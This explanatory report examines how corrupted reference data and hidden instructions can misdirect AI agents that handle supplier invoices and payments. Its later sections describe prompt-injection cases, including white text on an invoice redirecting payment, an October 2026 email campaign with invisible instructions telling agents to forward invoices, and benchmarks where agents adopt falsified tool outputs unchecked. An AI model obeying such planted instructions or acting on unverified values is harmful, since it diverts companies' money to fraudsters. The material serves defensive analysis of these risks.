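# Corrupted Reference Data and AI Agents That Make Payments or Purchases

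## How companies pay suppliers, and what AI agents now do in the process

Companies pay most of their bills from records, because the clerk who pays an invoice seldom knows first-hand who owns a bank account, what price a colleague negotiated or what a foreign currency is currently worth. Reference data means the stored or looked-up facts that a company uses to work out a payment, such as the payee, account number, price, unit, tax rate and exchange rate. When one of these is wrong, through error or fraud, a careful clerk can follow every instruction and still pay the wrong party or overpay the right one.

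AI agents now do part of this clerk's work. These are systems built on a language model that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They read invoices, compare them with orders and, in some products, order goods or send money. They depend on the same records as the clerk and do not produce those records themselves. The damage a false record can do depends on which steps of the payment process the agent handles and what it may do without a person's approval.

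### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a German manufacturer buys 1,000 pump housings from a Polish supplier for 430 zloty each, ignoring tax. The contract fixes the price in zloty, but the manufacturer pays in euros at the exchange rate on the day of payment.

Before anyone can order from a supplier, an employee has to enter it in the vendor master file, the company's record of its suppliers' names, tax numbers, contacts and bank details. The company takes the account number for later payments from this file, so a mistake in it affects every invoice until somebody notices. The purchasing department then issues a purchase order, which states the items, quantity and price. When the lorry arrives, warehouse workers count the housings and enter a goods receipt, the record of what came in. The supplier sends an invoice for 430,000 zloty.

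The invoice goes to accounts payable, the department that handles incoming bills. Before paying, its staff run a three-way match, comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt. If the warehouse rejected 20 of the housings, the receipt shows 980 and the invoice is 8,600 zloty too high. Many companies set a tolerance, the largest difference they accept without review. The match covers goods, quantities and prices, but not the supplier's bank details or the exchange rate.

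A task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of simulated jobs for testing general-purpose agents, shows how fiddly the match can be. The agent has to check six supplier invoices line by line, list every discrepancy and post only the invoices that match in full. In one variant, a goods receipt is corrected for rejected units while the agent is working, and an invoice that would have matched no longer does. In another, the accounting system returns only "submitted" after the first posting, so the agent must check the ledger to see what happened to the invoice.

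A matched invoice still needs approval from a manager authorized to spend that amount. It then waits for the payment run, the batch in which the company pays everything that has fallen due. The manufacturer converts its debt into euros at this stage. At 4.30 zloty per euro, it owes 430,000 ÷ 4.30 = 100,000 euros, and its bank transfers that sum to the account number in the vendor master file. Once an instant payment has reached the recipient's account, or a blockchain has confirmed a transaction, the sender's bank or software cannot take the money back on its own.

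The last step is reconciliation, in which accounting staff compare the bank statement with the company's ledger to check that each payment left in the right amount and settled the right invoice. This catches duplicate and missing payments, but it would not catch a false account number in the vendor master file, because the statement and the ledger would still agree.

### Which steps agents perform

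An AI agent works in a loop. The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, receives a task and perhaps some documents. It then writes a request to use a tool, such as a search of the purchase orders. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing the next step. The agent can do only what its tools allow. A tool that releases payments makes it possible for the agent to lose money directly, whereas an agent with only a search function can give bad advice. An agent's spending authority is the set of orders and payments it may make without asking anyone.

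The most detailed public account of such agents processing real supplier invoices comes from C3 AI, a software company that sells them. *How C3 AI's Finance Team Automated Invoice Triage Inside Its SOX Controls* (Levi, 2026) describes a trial of the product with the company's own accounts payable team, which receives thousands of invoices a month as PDFs, scans and email threads. An analyst forwards an invoice to the agent's inbox. The software recognises the supplier from stored data, then one agent matches each line of the invoice to a purchase order while another searches the supplier's earlier invoices for duplicates and lightly edited resubmissions. C3 AI split the two jobs because a single agent did both worse. Conventional rule-based software fetches records, attaches the PDF and archives the email. The analyst usually receives a link to the posted draft within a few minutes.

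As a listed American company, C3 AI must be able to show auditors how it handled any given invoice under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The agents therefore log what they considered and why they accepted or rejected it. The company also tuned the system to skip an invoice rather than post a wrong one, and to pass ambiguous cases to a person. Levi writes that a person still reviews most invoices. The account gives no accuracy rate, so it is better evidence of what the agents do than of how well they do it. The agents' work ends with an entry in the books, and they do not release money at any point in the workflow.

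Other documented cases give less detail and don't name the companies. Deloitte's *Hands off the task, eyes on the outcome* describes agents that process invoices at a global consumer products company. McKinsey's *How finance teams are putting AI to work today* describes a global biotech company that uses an agentic system to compare invoices with contracts and look for early-payment discounts, tiered prices and volume rebates that suppliers failed to apply.

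*Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, from the research firm Forrester, found agents most useful for reading data from invoices, for matching, and for handling exceptions such as a missing purchase order. Many organisations already read invoice data without staff. Work on fraud and risk is at an earlier stage. Forrester also warns buyers that "agentic branding is widespread, but real autonomy is not".

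Those announcements describe agents that do much more than the deployed ones. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a suite of agents that can add suppliers, run tax and compliance checks, execute payouts and reconcile transactions, and that request human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. These functions cover nearly the whole cycle, but the article reports a launch, so it shows only that they are available, not that companies use them. Earlier in the purchasing process, agents already negotiate terms with suppliers and close deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Some software sellers give agents much less authority. Tipalti's *AI in Accounts Payable*, a description of the firm's own software, states that a person must sign off on approval, payment release and any change to the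 vendor master file.

Surveys suggest that most companies are nearer the cautious end, though firms that sell accounts payable software paid for much of this research. *Finance leaders back AI spending in accounts payable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study of 231 decision-makers in Britain, the United States, France and Germany, commissioned by one such firm, Basware. Of these, 67% said their teams use AI in targeted accounts payable tasks, but only 39% said they were ready to scale it up. Even reading invoices is less routine than the marketing implies. *Agentic AI drives finance ROI in accounts payable automation* (AI News) reports that 20% of finance leaders have agents do invoice capture and data entry daily.

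It is harder to tell whether people check what the software proposes. In Medius' *Financial Census 2026*, a survey by another software seller, 90% of respondents said their organisation requires human approval of AI decisions, yet 45% said their teams often act on AI recommendations without human intervention. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35% work in organisations that require approval but have teams that often act without it, unless respondents distinguished between decisions and recommendations. Missing documentation may help to explain this, as 46% said that staff understand the approval thresholds but that nobody has formally documented them.

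In late 2026, most of the documented work by AI agents takes place between the arrival of an invoice and its approval. Agents are also available for supplier set-up, which comes earlier, and payment release, which comes later, but there is much less public evidence that companies use them.

### Levels of autonomy

"Agent" covers a wide range of freedom, from software that drafts a recommendation to software that holds the money. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on the security of agents in commerce, distinguish four levels:

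- Level 0, advisory: the agent analyses data and makes recommendations, and people take every action.
- Level 1, supervised: the agent proposes transactions and executes pre-approved types within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions.
- Level 2, delegated: the agent executes a broad range of transactions on its own within policy constraints, and people review its work periodically.
- Level 3, fully autonomous: the agent runs a portfolio or a financial operation with no human oversight of single transactions, and people set only the goals and constraints.

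C3 AI's invoice agents fit Level 1 best, though they post invoices and do not pay them. They don't meet Mao and colleagues' definition of an autonomous financial agent, which must hold assets or payment credentials and execute transactions without approval of each one. That paper deals mainly with Levels 2 and 3 and with payments over blockchains and web interfaces. It largely leaves out ordinary bank transfers, but the scale also applies easily to accounts payable.

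The German manufacturer's agent works at Level 2, so it may pay any matched and approved invoice from a supplier already in the vendor master file. On the day of payment, it fetches the account number and the exchange rate, computes the 100,000 euros and sends the transfer. Finance staff look through the list of payments afterwards. Documented deployments give their agents less freedom than this, but products on sale allow it. The agent's authority to pay is separate from its competence. Even if it reads every invoice correctly and makes no mistakes in division, it will pay the wrong sum if the rate it fetched is wrong.

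PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) describes the authority given to finance agents, rather than their tendency to invent facts, as the main risk. Companies have long relied on segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or system may create a supplier, approve its invoice and release its payment. An agent with access to email, purchasing, the accounting system and the bank connection could do all three under one login. This setup is convenient because each extra permission saves somebody a step, but language models don't require it.

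Some agents buy without an invoice or a payment run. They use an agent payment protocol, a shared technical standard that lets one program request and receive money from another without a person at a checkout page. In x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started, an agent requests something from a web server, such as a data feed. The server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and machine-readable payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats the request. Other protocols add mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay.

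The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects, launched a body in July 2026 to govern the x402 payment standard. Its 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services, though membership shows interest in the standard more than use of it. x402 supports cards as well as stablecoins, which are digital tokens that track an ordinary currency. For a buyer, it differs from the Polish invoice mainly because it leaves out much of the cycle. The seller sends the payment instructions moments before the agent pays, and there is no purchase order or goods receipt to check them against.

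### Supplier-payment fraud without agents

Criminals were exploiting payment records long before AI agents could read them, and their best-known method is business email compromise. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines this as a scam that targets businesses or individuals who work with suppliers or regularly make wire transfers. The fraudster uses deception or computer intrusion to compromise email accounts, or other channels such as phone numbers and virtual meetings, and cause an unauthorised transfer. A typical message appears to come from a known supplier and gives new bank account details.

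Victims filed 24,768 complaints of this kind with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and reported losses of $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion in 2024. The FBI ranks this crime second in reported losses, behind investment fraud. It made up about 2.5% of all complaints and nearly 15% of all reported losses, with an average loss of about $123,000 per complaint. Not all of these losses come from supplier fraud. The FBI describes a city government office in Oregon that reported a loss of over $6 million, and an elderly house buyer in Missouri who received false instructions, which appeared to come from a title company, for a payment of more than $1.3 million. On the other hand, the count leaves out victims who never complained.

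Surveys of companies give much higher rates, because they count attempts. In January 2026 the Association for Financial Professionals, a society for corporate finance staff, surveyed 465 treasury practitioners in the United States. Its *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) reports that 76% of their organisations faced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025. The rate was 79% in 2024 and 80% in 2023, according to Digital Transactions' *76% of U.S. Companies Were Subjected to Fraud in 2025* (2026). A single bogus email is enough to put a company in the 76%, so the figure is a poor guide to how much money was lost.

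The Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026) is more informative on that point. Among organisations that experienced fraud, 48% of those with annual revenue under $1 billion lost money, as did 66% of the larger ones. Paper cheques were the most common target, but cheque fraud has little to do with reference data. More relevantly, 33% of the organisations that experienced fraud named manipulated bank-transfer instructions as a source and 26% named invoice fraud, while only 3% named an insider. The association also reports that business email compromise affected 74% of organisations, but its chart of attack types counts only those that experienced fraud, and on that basis the share of all organisations would be nearer 56%.

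One respondent described such a fraud, in which a scammer took over an important supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". At the same time, the scammer asked the company to change the supplier's bank account details. Staff entered the new details before the treasury department could confirm them, so the company's system then listed the scammer's account number as the supplier's.

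## What reference data is and how it goes wrong

The scammer's account number became more dangerous once staff had entered it in the vendor master file, because the company would check later invoices against it. When the number was only on a fake invoice, checking it against the file could still reveal a mismatch.

### Reference data, transaction data and instructions

Transaction data describes a single event. In the pump-housing purchase, it includes the number of housings the warehouse counted and the total on the invoice. Reference data, such as the contract price of 430 zloty or the day's exchange rate, comes from outside the event.

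An instruction such as "pay by Friday" tells the agent what to do. It may be unauthorized, but it can't be inaccurate the way an account number can. "This invoice is due on Friday" is a factual claim, and the contract may contradict it. A language model receives both as text, so attackers can hide instructions in material the agent reads.

Data management specialists often use "reference data" more narrowly. NATO, citing the international standard ISO 8000-115, limits it to values that classify other data, such as country and currency codes. In a companion entry, NATO classes facts about suppliers as "master data". The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, also counts supplier data as master data and contrasts it with transaction data, which belongs to one event. Dataversity, a publisher on data management, writes that reference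 data has no standardized definition. The broad sense suits payments better because an agent relies on a supplier's account number and an exchange rate in the same way. An exchange rate also doesn't fit well into either narrower category, since it doesn't classify other data or describe a supplier.

Transaction data can become reference data. When the Polish supplier prints its account number on an invoice, the number is transaction data, a claim made in one document about one payment. If the agent copies it into the vendor master file, it becomes reference data for every later invoice. If the number is false, copying it over the true one also removes the mismatch that would have been a warning sign. An agent with permission to edit the file can do this in a single step, perhaps in a well-meant attempt to resolve the mismatch.

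In its manual, GAO asks auditors to trace selected values in a system back to their sources and to consider whether anyone has manipulated them along the way. The copied account number can be traced only to the invoice. Storing it in the file makes it look like the company's own record but adds no evidence that it is correct.

### Four ways a value can fail

A value in the payment process can be wrong in four ways:

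- **It is inaccurate.** An employee types 4.03 zloty per euro instead of 4.30.
- **It does not come from whom it claims.** An email with new bank details carries the Polish supplier's name, but a fraudster wrote it.
- **It is out of date.** The supplier closed its account last month and the file still lists it.
- **It is attached to the wrong thing.** The file holds a real account number under the wrong supplier.

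One failure can occur without the others. A genuine letter from the supplier may contain a mistyped account number, and confirming that the supplier sent the letter won't correct the number. A fraudster may also quote the supplier's true account number in a forged email to build trust before sending a false number.

A value attached to the wrong record is especially hard to spot because the value itself is valid. An account number listed under the wrong supplier still has the right format, and the account exists and accepts money. In a data analysis example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), an agent asks which store had the highest revenue. The tool returns the correct amount, $450,000, but names Store A instead of Store B. Checking whether the amount is plausible can't reveal the mistake, so the agent has to go back to the rows that connect amounts to stores.

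Tao and Yin gave agents questions about small tables and altered what the tools returned, while leaving the tables intact. Across nine combinations of language model and agent software, the agents answered nearly all the questions correctly when the tools worked. When the experimenters swapped a label, the success rate fell to 59%. The agents gathered fresh evidence in only 21% of the runs in which they saw a swapped label, compared with 67% when they saw outdated documentation. Looking again would have taken little effort, since the tables had only three to six rows. The models, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B, are well behind the best of late 2026, and the tasks did not involve payments, so the rates may not carry over to an accounts payable agent.

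Official records can also be hard to match to the right party. The US government keeps a list of parties excluded from federal contracts and other awards. When GAO tried to link this list to awards, it found that most exclusion records lacked the necessary unique identifier, because the database does not always require one. An agent that checks such a list may find an accurate entry but be unable to tell whether the entry refers to the supplier it is about to pay.

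### Where corruption enters

A value can be false before the company receives it. The supplier may make a mistake on its letterhead, or a fraudster may control the supplier's mailbox. In some cases the supplier does not exist. The Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* describes criminals who use AI to produce a complete supplier identity, with tax forms, a professional website and phone lines where voice software impersonates staff. The company may copy every detail correctly and still record false data, and comparing the documents will not reveal the fraud if the fraudster made them consistent.

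Reference data can also be corrupted in storage. An employee or intruder may edit the vendor master file, or someone may merge two suppliers with similar names and keep the wrong account. Stored values can become false without anyone changing them, as when a supplier switches banks. Some of these faults leave traces in the file. Jonathan Marks, a forensic accountant interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy, advises companies to look for supposedly separate suppliers that share a bank account.

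When data is corrupted in transit, the stored record is right but the agent receives something else. A faulty interface may drop a decimal place, or a program may return a saved copy of an old exchange rate. Tao and Yin's experiments model this case, which has the advantage that a correct value still exists for the agent to find. In a further test on public datasets, Tao and Yin let agents start again after a first attempt on corrupted data. The agents got the right answer in all 48 attempts when the tool now returned clean data, and in none of 48 when it still returned the false value.

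Finally, the agent can introduce an error itself by misreading a document. It may read a scanned 1 as a 7, or record a price per box as a price per piece. If an invoice lists two bank accounts and only one is for payments in euros, the agent may record the wrong one. In these cases the document is correct, so a person can catch the mistake by comparing it with the agent's entry. That comparison would not expose a forged invoice, because the agent's entry may match it exactly.

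### Error and fraud

Auditors distinguish error from fraud by intent. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. A wrong account number in the vendor master file is an error if a clerk mistyped it and fraud if the clerk secretly entered a cousin's. The standard warns that procedures effective for detecting error may not be effective for detecting fraud. It covers audits of financial statements, but the reason for the warning applies equally to payments.

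Suppose the manufacturer's agent accepts prices up to 5% above the contract without review. If an honest supplier's clerk adds a zero and bills 4,300 zloty per housing, the three-way match stops the invoice. Smaller errors may get through, but they cost little, and some are in the manufacturer's favour. A dishonest supplier that knows the tolerance will bill 451.50 zloty every time, which passes the match and brings in an extra 21,500 zloty, or 5,000 euros, on each order of 1,000 housings.

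The share of wrong values a control catches is a reasonable measure of how well it works against error, but it can be misleading for fraud, because a fraudster who finds one harmful value that passes can keep using it. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, makes a similar point about cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages by which computers identify one another. It compares designing for a hostile opponent to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

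Accidental errors can be systematic. If an employee enters a price per box as a price per piece, the mistake recurs with every order. But nobody chose that mistake to get past the company's controls, and it won't adapt when the controls change. A fraudster can adapt, and can also manipulate the data that the controls use for comparison. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a set of simulated payment frauds against AI agents, Srivastava and Paul (2026) warn that a patient seller can shift the price history an agent uses to judge new prices.

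A control can sometimes work without considering intent. Srivastava and Paul's detector for duplicate charges flagged all 28 simulated sessions in which a seller exploited repeated payment attempts, and 410 of the 411 in which an agent paid twice with no adversary involved. The detector could not distinguish the two situations. The difference will matter to the company later, when it decides whether to keep the supplier, but the company seldom knows at the time of payment. GAO notes that courts or a similar process ultimately determine whether an act is fraudulent.

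### Hard cases

Yesterday's exchange rate is out of date for the German manufacturer, whose contract requires the rate on the day of payment, even though that rate came from the right provider, was accurate when published and refers to the right pair of currencies. If the contract had fixed the rate at the invoice date, today's rate could be the wrong one. Whether a value is out of date therefore depends on a rule about which date counts. Without such a rule, anyone who can choose among several days' rates can gain at the other party's expense while using only true figures.

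The sale of a supplier is harder to classify. If a new owner buys the shares of the Polish company, the company is still the creditor and its account number may remain correct. If the new owner buys only the business and its unpaid invoices, the old company may keep the account but lose the right to the money. A payment would then go to the wrong party, even though the account number is unchanged and still belongs to the party named in the file. It makes more sense to call this record out of date than wrongly attached, because the link between the debt and the account was once right. To prevent the error, the paying company needs to hear about changes at its suppliers; more care when it first entered the account would not have helped. Unfortunately, a message announcing a takeover and a new bank account is also a natural pretext for fraud.

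Now suppose the supplier lists the housings at 430 zloty and then charges 559, which is 30% more. The list price is accurate, current and the supplier's own, so none of the four failures applies to it. The overcharge is in the transaction data, and the three-way match can expose it because the reference price is correct. Srivastava and Paul use a similar case, in which a seller with the right web domain and payment address delivers the service but overcharges for it. Checks on the seller's identity don't catch the overcharge because the identity is genuine.

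Their simulation also shows that a true price can help little when honest prices vary. They based it on very small purchases over x402, in which 4.8% of honest purchases cost more than 1.45 times the quoted price. Overcharging sellers charged between 1.15 and 1.70 times the quote. With its thresholds set to flag no more than about 10% of honest sessions, the detection software flagged 3% of the overcharging sessions and 6.5% of the honest ones, so it was no better than chance at finding this fraud. The manufacturer is in a better position because its contract fixes the price. But if its agent pays the 559 zloty and saves it as the normal price for a housing, the overcharge becomes reference data, and the next invoice for 559 zloty will look correct.

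### What a false value costs

If the account number in the vendor master file is changed, the whole 100,000 euros goes to a stranger. An exchange rate that is 2% too low does much less damage. At 4.214 zloty per euro instead of 4.30, the manufacturer pays about 102,000 euros, roughly 2,000 too much.

The smaller loss may last longer, however. A supplier that receives nothing will ask for its money, usually within weeks of the due date, which limits how many invoices a changed account can divert. A supplier that is overpaid by 2% has less reason to call. It would probably complain if it were underpaid, so the rate errors that persist tend to be those that cost the payer money. Neither the three-way match nor reconciliation would reveal the wrong rate.

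After 49 invoices of this size, the wrong exchange rate has cost the company as much as the one diverted payment. The company can reach 49 invoices quickly because it may use the same zloty rate for all its Polish suppliers, whereas each supplier has its own account number.

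## False data and hidden instructions

An outsider who wants the German manufacturer's money can try to plant a hidden instruction in material its agent reads, so that the agent obeys it as if it were a command from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The outsider can also use data-only corruption, which means supplying a false value that contains no instruction but misleads the agent during its normal work.

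Hidden instructions work because language models can confuse information with commands. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers on attacks and defences, explains that the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of an invoice reach the model as one stretch of text. Markers separate the parts, but nothing forces the model to treat the invoice only as information. Data-only corruption doesn't depend on this weakness, because even an agent that never confused information with commands would have to read values from somewhere and use them.

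Mao and colleagues treat market data and news feeds as channels for prompt injection, whereas *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a survey of trading agents, classifies attacks on information sources separately. Separating them is more useful for payments because the two kinds of attack need different defences.

### One invoice, several attacks

The manufacturer has told its agent to check and pay the Polish supplier's invoice for 430,000 zloty. An attacker could add a line to the PDF, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to send the money to another account. A person would not see the line, but the software that extracts the text would pass it to the agent with the rest of the invoice. If the agent complied, it would be carrying out the attacker's task instead of the one the manufacturer gave it.

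The attacker could instead change only the account number printed on the invoice. An agent that takes account numbers from invoices will follow the manufacturer's instructions exactly, find that the quantities and prices match, and send the money to the attacker.

One way to tell these attacks apart is to delete every sentence addressed to the agent and see whether the payment would still go wrong. Deleting the white text makes the first invoice harmless, but the second has no sentences addressed to the agent, so its payment would still go wrong.

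Some attacks combine false data with hidden instructions. In parameter manipulation, the attacker keeps the task the same but changes one of its details, for example with a planted note that "corrects" the invoice total to 530,000 zloty. The note is partly a claim about the invoice and partly a command to use a different figure. Forcepoint, a security company, tried something similar in its laboratory by hiding text in an email and giving the email to an AI summariser without safeguards. The summary showed different dates and an invoice amount more than five times the real one, with no sign of tampering. A test of one unprotected summariser doesn't show how often this would work, but it does show that the attacker doesn't need an agent with payment tools, since a manager who approves invoices from summaries could authorise the false amount.

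*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, a position paper by Qu, Xu and colleagues (May 2026), uses the term "judgment manipulation" for content that steers an agent's reasoning without any explicit instruction. Its examples include product reviews that lead a shopping agent to misjudge quality. On the Polish invoice, such content might be a paragraph praising the supplier's long record of accurate billing, which leads the agent to excuse a mismatch it would otherwise have passed to a person.

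According to *ANTIDOTE* (2026), a paper on shopping recommendations, repeated reviews can distort an agent's ranking of products even when they add no new facts. Its proposed defence merges claims about the same product feature, so that repeating a claim gives it less extra weight.

Qu and colleagues also state formally what resisting such manipulation would mean. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the outside data the agent must read and *J(q, d)* the agent's decision. An attacker adds content δ to the data. The agent has judgment integrity if

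*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*

for every δ that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it does not change the answer a correct reasoner would give. Praise for the supplier is irrelevant in this sense, since it does not alter what the manufacturer owes.

A false account number does not fit the definition well. The supplier's real account has not changed, so the agent's decision should not change either. But an agent that has only the invoice can't tell a forged number from a genuine new one. If it ignored all new numbers, it would also ignore those from suppliers that really had switched banks. Better reasoning about the invoice would not help, because the agent needs evidence from another source.

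### The October 2026 invoice emails

A fraud campaign in October 2026 combined a false invoice with a hidden instruction. *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, by Sublime Security, the email security company that found the campaign, dates the company's report on it to 26 October. It describes prompt injection as a risk to manage because no complete technical solution exists. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the company's findings in detail.

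The emails went mostly to financial controllers. They carried invoices for around $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company, and the sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's own firm. A fabricated reply chain suggested an ongoing conversation, and a 10% discount was about to expire. These details were meant for human readers, but the attacker had also hidden a short instruction for AI agents in characters that mail programs do not display. Any agent reading the mailbox was to forward the message and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts payable address at the same firm.

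Trent reports no payments resulting from the campaign and no cases of an agent at a targeted company forwarding the email. Sublime tried the message on several language models. Some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others flagged it as an attack and recommended reporting it. Trent gives no counts, so these tests don't provide a success rate.

The hidden instruction was meant to move the invoice closer to the people or software that make payments, perhaps with the added credibility of an internal sender. It contained no order for the agent to pay anyone, so the attacker still needed somebody to accept a false invoice. A filter that removed the invisible text would have left that invoice in the controller's inbox as an ordinary attempt at supplier fraud.

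Ordinary fraud of this kind is also common. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of over a million emails in which the sender impersonated chief executives and asked accounts payable departments to pay nearly $50,000. The emails included a fake invoice and a forged exchange with ServiceNow, a real software company. They targeted people rather than AI agents, although their wording showed signs of generative AI.

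Invisible characters are not proof of an attack on an agent, either. In a separate post, Microsoft (2026) describes a detection rule it built to find hidden AI instructions in email. The first version matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft refined it, the rule mainly found finance-themed phishing messages whose senders used the characters to get past spam filters.

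Other companies have found hidden instructions meant for agents. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), mentions financial losses from these websites. However, an AI system wrote that summary, and it names no victim or amount, so it is weak evidence that anyone lost money.

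### How often agents accept false values

There is no rate for data-only corruption from real cases, so the best figures come from experiments. Tao and Yin's tests with swapped labels and outdated documentation are part of a larger benchmark called ToxicBench. It uses a proxy, a small program between the agent and its tool, to alter the tool's answers without adding any instructions.

Tao and Yin ran each task with and without the alteration, keeping the question, table, model and agent software the same. Some alterations multiplied a total or reversed the sign of a growth rate, and others swapped the meanings of two columns. The agent received no error message, but the correct table stayed available.

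The largest test used a GPT model on 118 tasks in three agent frameworks, the software that runs the model's loop of tool calls. Task success fell from 99% to 67% with LangGraph, from 98% to 59% with smolagents, and from 92% to 66% with AutoGen. These rates cover all runs, but the altered data reached the agent in only 74% to 86% of them, so the drops understate the effect on an agent that receives a false value.

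A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the agent tried to check, so Tao and Yin separately counted unchecked adoption, meaning cases in which the agent gave the false answer without pointing out a problem or gathering fresh evidence. The table below gives the range across the three frameworks, as a share of the runs in which the agent saw altered data.

| Language model | Unchecked adoption of altered numbers and rankings | Unchecked adoption of altered labels, column meanings and documents |
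|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52–79% | 21–60% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24–68% | 21–58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17–26% | 0–26% |

The ranges are wide because the results depended heavily on the framework. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 79% of altered numbers unchecked in LangGraph and 52% in smolagents, but for labels and documents the order was reversed, with 21% in LangGraph and 60% in smolagents. A company therefore can't work out its exposure from the model alone. The table is based on 34 tasks with numbers and 24 with labels and documents, so small differences mean little. In one combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better on labels and documents when the data was false.

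The main tests leave out payments and use invented tables with at most 12 rows. Tao and Yin acknowledge that they have not tested naturally occurring errors. An accounts payable agent may do better, because a three-way match requires it to make some comparisons, or worse, because the correct account number may not be in any source it can check.

Agents showed even less resistance in a financial experiment. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) had agents based on seven language models give investment advice to ten users over 23 steps each, replaying the users' messages from an existing dataset. They ran each conversation once with correct market data and once with manipulated data. The manipulation inverted the risk scores of ten shares, so that Tesla went from 5, the riskiest score, to 1. It also adjusted other statistics to match, added slanted headlines and introduced a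 highly leveraged fund with a false score of 1.

With the manipulated data, the agents recommended at least one product too risky for the user in 65% to 93% of turns, depending on the model, compared with 46% to 78% with correct data. The rate was high even with correct data partly because the agents had only ten shares to choose from. More strikingly, no agent explicitly questioned whether the data was reliable in any of the 1,563 turns with manipulated data.

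Wu and colleagues made the manipulation extreme as a stress test. A simple comparison with a trusted source would have exposed every inverted score. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a subtler version that changed no risk score by more than one point. Their monitors did not detect it, and it still changed the recommendations 61% as much as the full attack.

The full attack barely changed the usual measure of recommendation quality, which is based on how good the shares are in general and not on whether they suit the user. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score fell from 0.744 with correct data to 0.723 with manipulated data. A company that judges its payment agent by the number of invoices it processes without complaint could miss a false account number in the same way, because the agent would process the affected invoices as smoothly as any others.

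### Would solving prompt injection be enough?

Given how much research goes into prompt injection, a company might hope that a complete solution would also protect its payments. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. If a competent agent makes a wrong payment, something it read caused the mistake.
2. What an agent reads can cause a wrong payment only by making the agent obey a command its user did not give.
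3. A complete solution to prompt injection would stop agents from obeying such commands.

If all three premises were true, a complete solution would prevent competent agents from making wrong payments. Premise 1 is reasonable as long as "competent" rules out misread documents and faulty arithmetic, and premise 3 follows from the definition of a solution. Premise 2 is false because corrupted data alone can cause a wrong payment, as the forged account number does even though the agent obeys only its user. It would be false even without attackers, because a clerk's typing error in the vendor master file can also misdirect a payment.

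CaMeL, one of the strongest existing defences, works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so text hidden in an invoice can't add a step. In their review, Qu and colleagues credit it with full protection against injected commands and forbidden flows of data, but none against judgment manipulation. In the manufacturer's case, the plan would be to read the invoice, match it and pay. The attacker only has to change one of the values used in that plan. CaMeL can also enforce rules about where a value may come from, but such a rule doesn't help when the approved source is wrong.

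A defender of the argument could widen the definition of prompt injection. Wang and colleagues describe it as untrusted input that manipulates a model's output and so hijacks the agent's behaviour, and a forged account number arguably does that. This makes premise 2 more plausible, at least for fraud, but it makes premise 3 much harder to satisfy, because solving prompt injection in this wider sense would require the agent to know which values are false, which is the original problem.

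The agent also cannot avoid the problem by ignoring outside data. Wang and colleagues found that many defences do well in existing tests by suppressing such data, then fail on tasks that require it. Paying an invoice is one such task, since the amount, due date and details of the goods delivered all come from outside the user's request. None of the eight defences they tested combined high trustworthiness, usefulness and speed.

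Better protection against hidden instructions would still stop the white text on the Polish invoice, many planted "corrections", and an attacker's orders to an agent to edit the vendor master file.

### Would stronger models notice?

Another reply is that data-only corruption is a temporary weakness, because more capable models should notice more anomalies. Some evidence supports this, mostly from *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which gave 14 models false search results, summaries and calculation results. Larger models generally adopted fewer of them. In web search, GPT-5.4-nano repeated a plausible false answer 83% of the time, and the larger GPT-5.4-mini did so 72% of the time. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 58% in the version that reasons before answering and 76% in the version that does not.

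The advantage was not consistent across tools. Yang and colleagues also ran part of the search test on four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and all four still adopted about half of the plausible false answers. They switched to the false answer 33% to 40% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Size and reasoning had not removed the weakness in these models, though newer ones may do better.

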